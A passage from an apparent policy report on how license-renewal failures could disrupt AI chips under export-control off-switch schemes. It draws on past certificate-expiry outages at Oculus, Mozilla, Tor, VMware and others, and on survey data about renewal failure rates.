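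A regulator might discover, for example, that it had approved 50,000 operating licenses after a faulty check of who owned the chips. Under a rule like the one that bound GoDaddy, it would have to cancel them all within days, including those of honest owners. Petrie's design has no early cancellation, so the chips would keep running until their licenses expired. In the meantime the regulator could repeat the check, and it could still refuse the next license.

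The web's rules similarly exempt short-lived certificates from mandatory revocation, since these will soon expire anyway. Shorter licenses would thus leave chips more exposed to an issuer outage, but give the regulator less reason to cancel a license early.

### When the issuer is a government

A private company usually has a strong commercial reason to restore its license server quickly. A regulator may stop issuing licenses even when its computers are working, because its staff are absent or its officials can't agree.

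A funding dispute between Congress and the president shut down much of the US government for 35 days from December 22, 2018. On January 10, the British internet company Netcraft reported that more than 80 certificates on government websites had expired and not been replaced, including some at NASA and the Justice Department. One Justice Department certificate had expired on December 17, so the shutdown only prolonged that lapse. That site's settings also made browsers reject any invalid certificate, so visitors couldn't click past the warning.

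In these cases the government was the user. The commercial authorities that issued the certificates, including GoDaddy for the Justice Department, were still operating, but the agencies lacked staff at work to obtain and install replacements. Under an operating-license scheme, the absent staff could be the people who approve everyone else's licenses, and the harm would then extend well beyond the government's own websites.

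Another shutdown, in the autumn of 2025, lasted 43 days. If licensing had stopped the whole time, a chip would have needed seven of Petrie's 6.8-day sample licenses in reserve to be sure of running throughout. A government could avoid this by exempting licensing staff from the shutdown or by automating routine renewals.

Government offices can also be slow when they are open. American companies need a permit from the Commerce Department to export many advanced chips. Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at the bureau that issues these permits had left thousands of export applications waiting. One official it quoted called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China were still awaiting a national security review almost two months after President Trump approved them.

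Even the bureau's ordinary pace would be far too slow for renewing operating licenses. Reuters reported that the average export application took 38 days in the 2023 fiscal year. If a renewal took that long and each license lasted 30 days, an owner would have to apply for the next license eight days before the current one began.

Renewals ought to be faster than export permits, because the regulator would already know the owner and the chip. It could sign renewals automatically unless an official had objected. A staff shortage would then delay refusals, so honest owners would keep their chips running, but so would smugglers whose cases officials had not yet reviewed.

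## Recovery when the repair depends on the expired credential

A device whose credential has expired needs a new one, and makers usually deliver repairs through an update program that checks that each update came from them. If that program depends on the expired credential, it stops working too, so the device needs a valid credential before it can receive one.

Chromecasts that nobody had reset could still fetch Google's repair, but technicians had to reach each of Cisco's restarted routers some other way. Oculus, Mozilla and VMware also had to repair expired products that customers already had, and all three published how they did it.

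### Oculus Rift headsets

The Oculus Rift was a virtual-reality headset that needed Oculus's software on a Windows PC. On March 7, 2018, almost every Rift stopped working because Oculus had let a certificate expire. The certificate proved that the software on an owner's PC was genuine. According to Sophos News (2018), the file that used it was part of the Runtime Service, a background program the headset can't run without.

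Tom's Hardware's *How To Patch Your Oculus Rift* (2018) reproduces Oculus's statements from that day. In the afternoon, Oculus advised owners to wait for an official fix. Shortly before 6 p.m. Pacific time, it said it was preparing a new certificate, but that the expired one "blocks our standard software update path."

Oculus therefore had to ask owners to run the repair themselves. It put a small program on its website, and an owner who downloaded it and selected "Repair" could open the Oculus app again. The app then downloaded the permanent fix, software signed with a new certificate. Oculus (2018) emailed the instructions to users and said that anyone whose app still opened would get the update automatically.

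PC Gamer's *Oculus has fixed the Rift outage that affected all users (Updated)* (2018) quotes a company co-founder saying the Rift was back at about midnight, and UploadVR's *Oculus Finally Fixes The Rift Runtime Error With Downloadable Patch* (2018) puts the downtime at almost a full day. Those times mark when the repair became available, but an owner who missed the email about it still had a headset that didn't work.

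Companies still use this kind of manual repair. In January 2026, a certificate problem stopped two Mac programs for configuring Logitech mice and keyboards, and Logitech (2026) directed customers to a patch on its website.

### Firefox add-ons

Add-ons are small programs that add features to the Firefox browser, such as ad blocking. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has required them to be signed since 2015 because malicious add-ons had become a serious problem. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that each add-on has its own certificate, but nearly all relied on one intermediate certificate, which expired just after 01:00 UTC on May 4, 2019.

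According to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019), Mozilla knew when the intermediate certificate for signing add-ons would expire and had already generated a replacement, but the teams that ran the signing servers thought Firefox ignored expiry dates. After an earlier outage, Mozilla had stopped Firefox from checking the dates on individual add-ons' certificates, but Firefox still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. Mozilla's testers had no routine for running the browser with a future date, which would have exposed the mistake.

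The new certificate Mozilla had ready evidently couldn't get existing add-ons working again, since staff had to create another. Re-signing more than 15,000 add-ons would have taken too long, and users would have had to update some of them by hand. Mozilla instead worked on two repairs at once. One was a new version of Firefox that would use an earlier date when checking add-ons. The other, which was ready first, was a new intermediate certificate with the expired one's public key. Google later used the same method for the Chromecasts.

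Mozilla then had to get the new certificate into millions of browsers. The fastest channel was Normandy, a system for running experiments, called Studies, on users' browsers. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) explains that browsers contacted Normandy every six hours, but checked the main alternative only every twelve. However, Normandy delivered a special kind of add-on, and Firefox was rejecting add-ons. Mozilla solved this by signing the add-on with the new certificate, which Firefox could trace to Mozilla's root certificate, which was still valid and already installed in every copy of the browser.

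Mozilla began sending out the repair in under nine hours, and most users received it within another six to twelve. Part of the delay came from sensible precautions. Mozilla kept the root's private key offline in a secure location, and an engineer had to drive there to use it. The first few certificates were slightly wrong, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. Mozilla had also switched off its signing service early in the outage, so staff had to work around that before they could sign the repair.

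Firefox normally rechecked each user's add-ons about once a day, at a different time for each user, so many people's add-ons were still working hours after the certificate expired. About six hours after the expiry, Mozilla limited the damage in the meantime by telling browsers to delay further checks (Mooney, 2019, *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*).

A rough calculation suggests how much this helped. Suppose that every browser was online, that the daily checks fell evenly over 24 hours, and that each browser picked up a fix at a random moment in the six hours after its release. Browsers would have received the order to delay checks nine hours after the expiry on average, by which time

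9 ÷ 24 = 37.5 percent

of users with add-ons would have lost them. If those users had instead had to wait for the new certificate, the average would have been about twelve hours, and half would have lost their add-ons.

The repair did not reach Firefox on Android, very old versions of the browser, some company networks that intercept encrypted traffic, or people who had turned off Studies. Mozilla issued new versions of Firefox for most of these users within 48 hours, but didn't release its last fix until May 24, almost three weeks after the expiry. By then it had put out six Firefox releases and eight versions of the special add-on, some of which corrected faults in earlier ones. Mozilla also supplied separate repairs for versions as old as Firefox 47.

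Mozilla sent the first repair through a channel built for experiments, so users who wanted it had to allow Mozilla to collect data about their browser, which some had deliberately turned off. Mozilla later deleted a week's worth of this data from all desktop users. Its engineers recommended a separate emergency channel that would reach everyone who accepts automatic updates. They also noted that the new intermediate certificate would expire in 2025.

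### Tor Browser loses a protection

Tor Browser is a modified version of Firefox for people who need to hide their identity and location. Its higher security levels rely on NoScript, an add-on that restricts the programs a website can run in the browser. gk (2019) told users in a Tor Project blog post, *NoScript Temporarily Disabled in Tor Browser*, that the certificate expiry had disabled NoScript and broken those levels.

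Firefox's signature check failed closed by refusing to load NoScript, an add-on it couldn't verify. But NoScript was the browser's protection against website programs, so that protection failed open and the programs could run. A user who reported the fault to the Tor Project considered this the more serious bug. A reader of gk's post suggested that the browser block all website programs whenever NoScript is missing.

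Mozilla's emergency repair couldn't reach Tor Browser users. The Tor Project's *Re-enable NoScript after Mozilla bug #1549078* includes a complaint that Tor Browser disables Studies, which left it "blocked by default from repair." The Tor Project had to build a new version of the browser, 8.0.9, which users had by May 7.

Until then, gk suggested that people who depended on the higher levels could turn off the signature check in the browser's advanced settings and turn it back on after the update. Some readers objected that this taught users to disable a security feature. The browser's other bundled add-on kept working because the Tor Project got it from its publisher, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, rather than from Mozilla. According to a reply under the post, the project had done this in case Mozilla made a mistake with its own add-ons.

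### A forgotten time limit in VMware's software

VMware's ESX lets one physical server run many virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. In August 2008, customers who had installed Update 2 for ESX 3.5, or for its sister product ESXi 3.5, found that the software treated their valid licenses as expired once the server's clock reached August 12. Network Computing's *VMware's Virtual Mea Culpa* (2008) quotes chief executive Paul Maritz's explanation that VMware had left code from the test versions active in the finished product.

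Software makers often put a time limit in test versions to stop people from using them after the finished product comes out. VMware had failed to switch off the time limit in this case, and its quality checks had missed the mistake.

eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008) carries an administrator's observation that virtual machines already running were unaffected. The failure stopped people from turning on a virtual machine, resuming a suspended one, or moving a running one to another server. A company could therefore have noticed nothing until it restarted something.

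Customers soon found they could start their virtual machines again by setting the server's clock back to August 10. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) listed this as a workaround but warned of very serious side effects. Some virtual machines took the time from the server, and a wrong date could break databases, mail servers and the systems that manage a company's user accounts.

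VMware's website still worked, so the company could deliver a patch, but the expiry made it harder to install. Administrators commonly move a server's virtual machines elsewhere before patching it, and this was one of the functions the expiry had stopped. To empty a server first, they would have had to set the clock back or shut the virtual machines down.

According to Redmond Channel Partner's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008), VMware had released emergency patches by August 13 and reissued the whole update on August 14. VMware's *Updated U2 releases out; letter from Paul; build numbers* (2008) acknowledged that some customers had not received its emails about them. A month later, The Register's *Maritz apologises to VMware customers again* (2008) quoted an assurance that VMware had removed all such time limits from its business products and would not use them again.

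That permanent fix isn't available for an operating license, which is meant to expire. In its notice, VMware also answered a question about whether it could issue a patch within the hour that opened a "licensing backdoor," saying that its code had none. The designer of a chip license would want to be able to give the same answer.

### Bypasses and repairs

In the table, "temporary relief" means anything that helped users before the lasting repair was ready.

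| Outage | Temporary relief | Lasting repair | When the repair was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift, 2018 | None from Oculus | Newly signed software, after a patch installed by hand | Almost a day |
| Firefox, 2019 | Mozilla delayed the checks | Replacement certificate | Under 9 hours for most users, 20 days for the last |
| Tor Browser, 2019 | Users switched off the check | New version of the browser | Within 3 days |
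| VMware ESX, 2008 | Customers set the clock back | Software without the time limit | By the next day |

Replacement credentials and software have to come from the issuer or the maker, but owners can change a clock or a setting themselves once they know the method. These bypasses therefore often bring relief before a replacement arrives. Cisco's technicians and some Chromecast owners also used them.

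A chip license built to withstand tampering by the chip's owner would deliberately rule out two repairs, setting back the date and switching off the check. Petrie's chips would have no calendar date to set back, and their owners could not switch off the check. The minimum version in Petrie and Aarne's licenses might also stop owners from returning to older software, as SoftBank did.

Past recovery times may understate how long a chip outage would last, because some owners could bypass the expired check before the maker repaired it. An outage ends when the owner bypasses the check or the maker's repair is in place, whichever comes first. If a chip has no bypass, the outage lasts until the repair. Suppose a VMware customer learned after four hours that setting the clock back would bypass the check, and could have installed the patch after thirty. The customer would have been without service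 for four hours, but for thirty if the software had been as hard to bypass as a chip license.

Recorded outage lengths most understate the time to a proper repair when customers are counted as recovered once they have a working bypass. The length of the Rift outage already reflects a proper repair, because most owners had to wait for Oculus's patch.

### When the issuer can simply send a license

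A proponent of licensing could reply that these companies were slow because they had to invent a repair. Mozilla had to design a certificate that would fit thousands of existing signatures and then find a way to deliver it. A chip regulator would issue licenses every day, so if one failed to arrive, it could send another. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approvals could be automatic under normal conditions, in which case the replacement might take minutes.

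This reply is convincing for the most ordinary failures, such as a missed renewal or a lost message. A license also needs less protection on its way to the chip than an Oculus update did. The chip checks the signature on the license itself, so the license can arrive through a secure website, by email or on a USB stick. If the regulator's website certificate expired, the owner could still get valid licenses another way. A regulator could also make up for the lack of a bypass by signing unusually long licenses during an emergency.

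But the reply works only if the chip can receive a license while it is halted, so the designer must keep the parts that receive licenses running after a lapse. It also works only if the problem is a missing license. If faulty firmware made chips reject valid licenses, sending more would not help, and the manufacturer would have to write, test and deliver new firmware, much as VMware did. And if the regulator's own signing system had failed, the regulator would have to repair it before issuing new licenses.

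Recovery could thus be faster than in the historical cases if the issuer is working and only has to resend a license, but slower if the fault is in the issuer or the license check.

### Petrie's 2025 off-switch

A license check built into a chip's circuits is harder to remove than one in firmware, but also harder to repair. Ansari considers Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* the most detailed design for such a check. It would place thousands of small circuits called security blocks throughout the chip, and each block would control a simple operation the chip needs.

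Each block has its own usage allowance and renews it as follows:

1. The block generates a nonce, a long random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

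The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that let a chip keep unused licenses in permanent memory, where they would survive a power cut. In the newer main design, an owner can't build up such a reserve because nobody can sign a license for a random number that the block hasn't generated yet. After a power cut across a whole site, every block on every chip would need a new license before work could resume.

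Petrie illustrates the scale of the system with a million chips, 1,000 blocks on each, and two licenses per block each day. The issuer would have to sign two billion licenses a day, or

2,000,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23,000 a second.

Suppose one site with 100,000 of those chips loses power and needs 100 million licenses at once. If the issuer keeps reserve signing capacity equal to half its normal capacity, and uses only that reserve for the site, signing the licenses takes about 2.4 hours. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, or one gigabyte for the site, which a slow satellite link of 10 megabits a second could send in 13 minutes.

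A power cut would add a few hours to an outage if the issuer approved requests automatically and the site could reach it. The greater danger is a storm or earthquake that cuts both the site's power and its network connection. Petrie proposes making licenses valid for days, so that the operator has time to restore a lost connection, and planning for satellite links or the physical transport of storage devices. The longer validity helps only while the chips stay on, because chips that lose power on the first day of a five-day license lose the other four days.

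With physical delivery, someone would also have to carry the nonces out to the issuer before anyone could bring licenses back, and the process would have to start over if the chips lost power again in the meantime. Because the nonces have to leave the site, this also rules out Petrie and Aarne's one-way data diode for isolated sites. Petrie acknowledges that operators of such sites may be reluctant to let any data leave.

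One of Petrie's alternative blocks could ease the problem. It builds its nonce from its own identity and a counter in permanent memory instead of a random number, so the next nonce is predictable. An issuer could in principle sign a license in advance for use after a power cut, although Petrie doesn't propose this. Every block on the chip would have to work this way, whereas Petrie recommends mixing several types. The counter's memory would also limit the number of restarts. Petrie considers 2,000 bits enough for daily licenses over five years, which would use 1,825. If each restart used one extra license, the remaining 175 bits would allow about one restart every ten days.

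Losing the issuer's keys would be far worse than a power cut. In Petrie's main design, the manufacturer hardwires the public key into the chip so that nobody can change it. The issuer therefore couldn't send chips a new public key, as it could if the key were stored in firmware. If every copy of the matching private key were destroyed, chips would run until their current allowances ended or they lost power, then stop permanently. Mozilla and Google could revive existing products with a new certificate because they still had the old private keys.

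Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places, in specialized secure hardware with strict access controls. This should make accidental loss very unlikely, as long as one mistaken command can't erase every copy. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips as a precaution against theft. This would also limit the damage from a lost key to one batch, though the issuer would have more keys to manage.

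Sharing control of the keys complicates recovery. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licenses could require signatures from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. If five governments must all sign, permanently losing one government's key would disable every chip. If any three signatures are enough, licensing can continue after the loss of two keys but not three.

A fault in the blocks themselves could also stop legitimate use, as Petrie acknowledges. The thousands of blocks are redundant as a defense, since someone trying to defeat the control would have to disable most of them. They aren't redundant for an honest owner, because one block that wrongly stops can spoil the chip's results. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing this way, the chance that at least one fails is

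1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1 percent.

Petrie expects chip makers to manage this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits. They can test each chip before selling it, and they often sell chips with a few defective parts disabled. But a design error that testing missed would be on every chip of that model, and the manufacturer couldn't remove it with a patch as VMware did. The owners would need new chips unless the issuer could find a form of license that avoided the fault.

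## How often renewals fail, and whether shorter lifetimes help

A collection of outages can't show how often renewals fail, because it leaves out the renewals that worked. Calculating the failure rate requires the total number of attempted renewals, both manual and automated. Companies report at least the embarrassing failures, but they don't announce when a certificate is replaced on time.

Large failures also get more publicity. Suppose that in one year 10,000 lapses last an hour each and ten last twenty hours each, for an average of about 1.02 hours. If journalists cover one in a thousand of the short lapses and all of the long ones, readers will hear of ten of each, with an average length of 10.5 hours. They would overestimate the average length about tenfold and underestimate the number of lapses by a factor of about 500.

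### Looking for a denominator

By late 2025, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt was often issuing ten million certificates a day. If these were all renewals and one in a million failed, there would be about ten failures a day, or 3,650 a year. A very reliable process could therefore produce a long list of outages. But these totals count only successful issuances. When an owner doesn't replace a certificate, the authority can't tell whether the owner forgot, the renewal program broke or the website closed.

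Two early studies of Let's Encrypt ran into this problem. *No domain left behind* (2016) followed website names over time and found that more than 70 percent still had a certificate after a year. The certificates lasted ninety days, so each of those names had gone through about four renewals. If the same share of names dropped out each time, that share was at most about

1 − 0.70<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 8.5 percent.

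*Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that owners never renewed about 15 percent of certificates, and suggested that they had tried the free service and decided not to continue. The true failure rate was probably much lower than 15 percent, because that figure includes owners who closed their sites or chose another certificate authority.

Other researchers have looked for expired certificates in ordinary web traffic. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) summarizes a study by Akhawe and colleagues, who monitored almost four billion secure connections made by 300,000 browser users over nine months in 2012 and 2013. Of the certificates they saw, 1.54 percent failed the browser's checks, and about 7 percent of those had expired. That comes to

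0.0154 × 0.07 ≈ 0.0011,

or about one certificate in 930.

Turning this into a yearly rate requires knowing how long certificates stay expired. Treated as a snapshot, the figure implies about 1.3 lapses a year for every 100 certificates if the average lapse lasts thirty days, and 39 if it lasts one day. Lapses in the study seem to vary in length, since about a quarter of the affected sites appear to have fixed the problem within a week. The data also predate free automatic renewal.

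Studies of cloud computing failures are more recent but don't isolate certificates. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 incident reports from five large cloud systems, 429 of them from the software company Atlassian. The failure categories it names include configuration errors, software bugs and exhausted resources, but not expired credentials. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors caused the most cloud failures in 2020, followed by overload and network faults. That ranking comes from Microsoft's and Google's clouds, because Amazon gave a cause for only 2.1 percent of its events. An expired certificate could be counted under several of these categories, as it could in Ofcom's telecom statistics.

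Classifying every outage correctly would give only the share caused by certificates. If that share were 2 percent, calculating how often renewals fail would still require the number of renewals that succeeded.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of August 31, 2026

Sometimes it is hard to tell whether an outage belongs in the count. On August 31, 2026, Microsoft 365, an online email and office software service, failed for customers around the world and took about three days to recover fully.

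Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026), a blog post from that evening, blamed a forgotten certificate renewal. Its evidence was an error message about an expired certificate, which a reader had received while trying to change a customer's settings. In updates copied in IsDown's *Users may experience issues when utilizing multiple Microsoft 365 services* (2026), Microsoft instead blamed a "core authentication configuration" and did not mention a certificate.

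Messageware (2026), which sells security software for email servers, considered the certificate theory plausible but noted that Microsoft had not confirmed it. According to Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026), Microsoft published a post-incident report in September, but its public summary does not identify an expired certificate as the cause.

The error message is good evidence that part of Microsoft's system was using an expired certificate, but it doesn't show that the expiry started the outage. A faulty configuration could, for example, have directed servers to an old certificate that Microsoft had already replaced. The cause remains unconfirmed, so this outage shouldn't count as an expired-certificate failure, though a researcher who relied on headlines would count it as one. Microsoft's statements would lead a researcher to record a configuration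 error instead.

Large outages at Microsoft can also have causes unrelated to credentials. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes another widespread Microsoft 365 failure, on November 12, to a Windows defect that made servers unresponsive under heavy load.

### Surveys from companies that sell certificate tools

The most widely quoted figures come from surveys of businesses. DigiCert (2025) reported that 45 percent of the organizations it surveyed had downtime from certificate problems in the past year, and that 37.5 percent blamed expired certificates. In its announcement, DigiCert doesn't state how many respondents there were or how it found them.

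CyberArk (2025) presents a January 2025 survey by the polling company Censuswide of 1,201 security and IT decision-makers in six countries, all at organizations with at least 500 employees. Of these respondents, 72 percent reported at least one certificate-related outage in the past year, 67 percent reported outages monthly and 45 percent weekly.

DigiCert and CyberArk both sell certificate management, so alarming results help their business. The results may still be true, but some of CyberArk's are odd. If the percentages all refer to the full sample, 67 of every 72 affected organizations had outages at least once a month. One would expect far more to have had only one or two in a year. Some respondents may have counted every expired certificate on an internal test machine, while others counted only failures that customers noticed. CyberArk says only 26 percent reported monthly outages in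 2022, and such a steep rise could partly reflect a change in who answered or how they understood the question.

The surveys count organizations, and a large organization can have thousands of certificates. DigiCert's *Certificate Management at 47-day Speed* (2026) describes a newer survey of 1,001 decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Australia. In this one, 34 percent reported an outage from an expired certificate, and 56 percent managed more than 1,000 certificates. If such outages happen independently, a 34 percent chance of having at least one in a year corresponds to an average of

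−ln(1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.42 outages a year.

For an organization with 1,000 certificates, that is one outage a year for every 2,400 certificates. If an organization of the same size had an outage every week, as 45 percent of CyberArk's respondents reported, the rate would be one a year for every 19 certificates. The two surveys are therefore consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of more than 100, and neither is a sound basis for predicting how often a new licensing system would fail.

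### Expected lapses per year

Without a reliable failure rate, it is still possible to work out how the number of lapses depends on it:

expected lapses per year = devices × (365 ÷ lifetime in days) × chance that a renewal finally fails.

The middle term is the number of renewals each device needs in a year. A renewal "finally" fails if the credential expires despite every retry and repair attempt. A renewal that fails on Monday but succeeds on Tuesday, before the credential expires, doesn't count as a final failure.

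For 10,000 devices with ninety-day certificates and a final failure rate of one in 10,000, the formula gives

10,000 × (365 ÷ 90) × 0.0001 ≈ 4 lapses a year.

The formula assumes that each device renews on the last day. If it renews earlier, the interval between renewals is the lifetime minus the time left on the license. For example, DigiCert (2026) estimates that a business with 1,000 certificates would need roughly 8,000 new ones a year if each lasted 47 days. Renewing each with 16 days left would raise that to nearly 11,800.

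Shortening the lifetime also changes the chance of final failure, and most of the disagreement is about this effect. Some faults, such as a lost message, affect a particular renewal, so more renewals mean more of these faults. Others come from a change outside the renewal process. If an engineer deletes a password that the renewal program needs, every renewal will fail until someone restores it. Cutting certificate lifetimes from 200 days to 47 makes renewals about four times as frequent, but it doesn't make this mistake more frequent.

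Shorter certificate lifetimes may leave an operator less time to notice a failed renewal. Suppose somebody has a 10 percent chance each day of discovering that the renewal program is broken. If it breaks thirty days before the certificate expires, there is a 4 percent chance that nobody discovers the fault in time. The chance rises to 21 percent with fifteen days left and 73 percent with three.

### The vote to shorten web certificates

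The companies that issue web certificates once opposed shorter lifetimes. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) records that 24 of them voted against a proposal to limit lifetimes and only Let's Encrypt voted for it. Browser makers split two to two. The following month, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) made a smaller cut to the maximum lifetime, from 39 months to 825 days. Browser makers lowered the limit to 398 days in 2020.

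By April 2025, opposition to shorter certificate lifetimes had almost disappeared. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 issuers in favor, none against and five abstaining, and all four participating browser makers supported it. The supporters included DigiCert, GlobalSign and GoDaddy, which had voted against shorter lifetimes in 2017. Automatic renewal had become much more common since then, and some issuers, including DigiCert, sold it.

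Helme welcomed the result in *Shorter certificates are coming* and set out the schedule. The table applies the formula to each stage for an owner with 10,000 certificates. The third column assumes, purely for illustration, that one renewal in 1,000 finally fails.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime allowed | Expected lapses a year | Failure rate needed to stay at 9 lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 9 | 1 in 1,000 |
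| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 18 | 1 in 2,000 |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 37 | 1 in 4,000 |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 78 | 1 in 8,500 |

Proponents expect the failure rate to fall by at least this much. Someone who renews a certificate by hand once a year can forget the date, or leave the company without telling a successor how to renew it. At eight or more renewals a year, manual work becomes so tedious that most owners will automate it. They also get more practice, and a program that runs every month will reveal a fault within weeks of the change that caused it, while the engineer responsible still remembers it. With yearly renewal, the fault could go unnoticed for most of a year.

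Critics doubt that everyone will automate. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes the Taiwanese issuer TWCA, one of the five that abstained, as calling the reduction from 100 days to 47 "too drastic." TWCA feared that some website owners who couldn't automate would give up encryption altogether, partly because browsers show a much more alarming warning for a site with an expired certificate than for a site that never had one.

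Each renewal may also involve more steps. An issuer can reuse an earlier check that a customer controls a web address, but only for a limited time. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), the message that put the proposal to a vote, describes cutting that limit from 398 days to 10. CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July that the limit had fallen to 200 days. Under the ten-day limit, almost every renewal of a 47-day certificate will need a new check, which can fail even when the issuer and the renewal program are both working.

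Replacing a credential can also break a working system. Turscak (2021), in *Notification*, reports Microsoft's preliminary finding that an error while replacing signing keys disrupted sign-in to Teams, Exchange and other services for more than 14 hours that March. The formula doesn't count this as a lapse, but replacing credentials more often creates more chances for such errors.

Shorter lifetimes tend to leave less time to fix a failed renewal before the certificate expires, as critics say, but owners can preserve some of that time by renewing more often. *Atlas* (2026) proposes a system for certificates on household and industrial devices that starts renewal thirty days before expiry. A 47-day certificate could leave the same thirty days if the device renewed it every 17 days, or about 21 times a year.

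That isn't possible with the shortest web certificates. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made optional 160-hour certificates available to all its users. They last about 6.7 days, almost exactly as long as Petrie's sample license for an AI chip. If a program tries to renew one halfway through, staff have 80 hours to fix a failure. When a renewal fails at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the certificate expires at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, so staff who don't work weekends have only Monday to fix it.

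### How automatic renewal fails without anyone noticing

Several incidents in 2026 support the critics' point that automated renewal can still fail. In the worst of them, the renewal program stopped working weeks before the certificate expired without anyone knowing.

MIT xPro, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's site for professional courses, had a ninety-day certificate from Let's Encrypt. Patti (2026), in *MIX XPro Outage #7*, reports that the site's renewal program started on time on May 4, with thirty days left. The program had to prove that MIT controlled the web address, but the proof never went through. Let's Encrypt eventually discarded the request, and the program kept waiting for a response. The certificate expired on June 3, and engineers received their first alert nine minutes later, when the site was already returning errors.

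MIT traced the failed proof to a missing condition in its own code, which had made another company, Fastly, request a certificate for a server Fastly wasn't supposed to manage. An engineer asked the AI model Claude to read the logs. Claude found the abandoned request and recommended deleting it, but didn't find the missing condition. The site was back an hour after the first alert. The thirty days of slack hadn't helped because neither the program nor the staff had used them.

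ImprovMX, an email-forwarding company, broke its certificate renewals in April by incorrectly replacing a password-like credential that its renewal program needed. The program then failed silently until the certificate on the company's outgoing mail servers expired on May 14 (Tse, 2026, *Post Mortem*). An outside service that was supposed to warn of approaching expiry dates didn't do so. Staff learned of the outage from a customer's complaint about five and a half hours after it began and fixed it in 42 minutes.

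Certainly, a certificate authority, made a similar mistake with its own test sites, which let browser makers check how their software handles valid, revoked and expired certificates. According to the company's report on Mozilla's public bug tracker (djeffery, 2026, *Certainly*), an update to another organization's software had made it incompatible with Certainly's renewal system. The certificates on the "valid" and "revoked" sites expired on June 8, and nobody noticed for 23 days.

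In 2025, after a 49-hour outage, Certainly had tried to make these sites more reliable by having the system use a saved copy of the last certificate if it couldn't get a new one. This would have helped during a short interruption, but the saved copies expired too, and the system kept using them. Without this fallback, the sites would have gone offline and triggered an alarm. Instead they stayed online with certificates that browsers rejected, and a monitor that should have detected this was set to ignore certificate errors. The system recorded an error every time it restarted, but didn't send those errors to anyone.

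Manual renewal also depends on staff receiving alerts and acting on them. Lucidworks' *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026) describes a certificate that the search-software company had to renew by hand. An alert went to an internal channel thirty days before the certificate expired on July 27, but nobody acted on it. From July 1, a fault between two suppliers' products stopped alerts from reaching the staff responsible.

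| Organization | How it renewed | Warning before expiry | Time from expiry to discovery | Time from discovery to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT xPro | Automatically | None reached staff | 9 minutes | 1 hour |
| ImprovMX | Automatically | Outside monitor gave none | 5 hours 25 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Certainly | Automatically | None reached staff | 23 days | about 7 hours |
| Lucidworks | By hand | One alert, ignored | within 23 minutes | about 1 hour |

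The repairs were all fairly quick once somebody knew what was wrong. At ImprovMX and Certainly, nobody was working on the problem for most of the outage. Better detection would have helped them more than faster issuance.

But these incidents don't show that warnings usually fail. When a renewal breaks and the warning works, an engineer fixes it and there is no outage to report. If one renewal in 100 breaks and one warning in 100 fails, and the two are unrelated, only one renewal in 10,000 will end in a lapse, but every published report of a lapse will describe both failures. Certainly's case became public partly because certificate authorities must disclose rule violations, even when hardly anyone is harmed.

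Failures at one organization may also be related. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) examined a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service and found that similar causes often recurred within a short period. Certainly's test sites failed twice in 13 months, the second time after the company had made the improvements it promised after the first. An average failure rate across many organizations could therefore be much too low for some and too high for others.

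If a monitor sends no alerts, every certificate may be fine or the monitor may be broken. One remedy is to have the monitor report every successful check and have a separate system raise an alarm if those reports stop. The certificate authority Certainly instead found its expired certificates through a monthly manual review, which was much too slow for certificates that last thirty days and would be useless for ones that last six.

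### Too early to measure the new limits

In DigiCert's 2026 survey, 34 percent of organizations reported an expiry outage, slightly fewer than the 37.5 percent of the year before. DigiCert calls the figure "relatively stable." It provides almost no evidence about shorter lifetimes, because the survey took place in May 2026, two months after the 200-day limit began. A 200-day certificate issued on the first day wouldn't expire until about October 1. Some owners also still have certificates from before the change, which can last until mid-April 2027.

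Evidence that automation reduces outages is similarly thin. SecurityBrief US reports a survey in which 64 percent of respondents had improved their automation and 60 percent had seen fewer outages. These may not be the same organizations, and those that invested in automation may also have improved their record-keeping and staffing. Companies with automation may be few. Only 10 percent said they already had it in place, according to DigiCert's press release, though this may understate the share because the question was about barriers to automation, and people with a working system may have chosen another answer.

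A better test would follow the same owners as their certificate lifetimes get shorter, and record every failed renewal, how much time was left before expiry and whether the certificate lapsed. Renewal programs already log most of this information. Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates could provide results years before the 47-day limit takes effect. But their first users are likely to be the owners who trust their automation most, so a low failure rate among them wouldn't show how often renewals would fail for owners who had no choice.

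## What a license lapse would cost an AI data center

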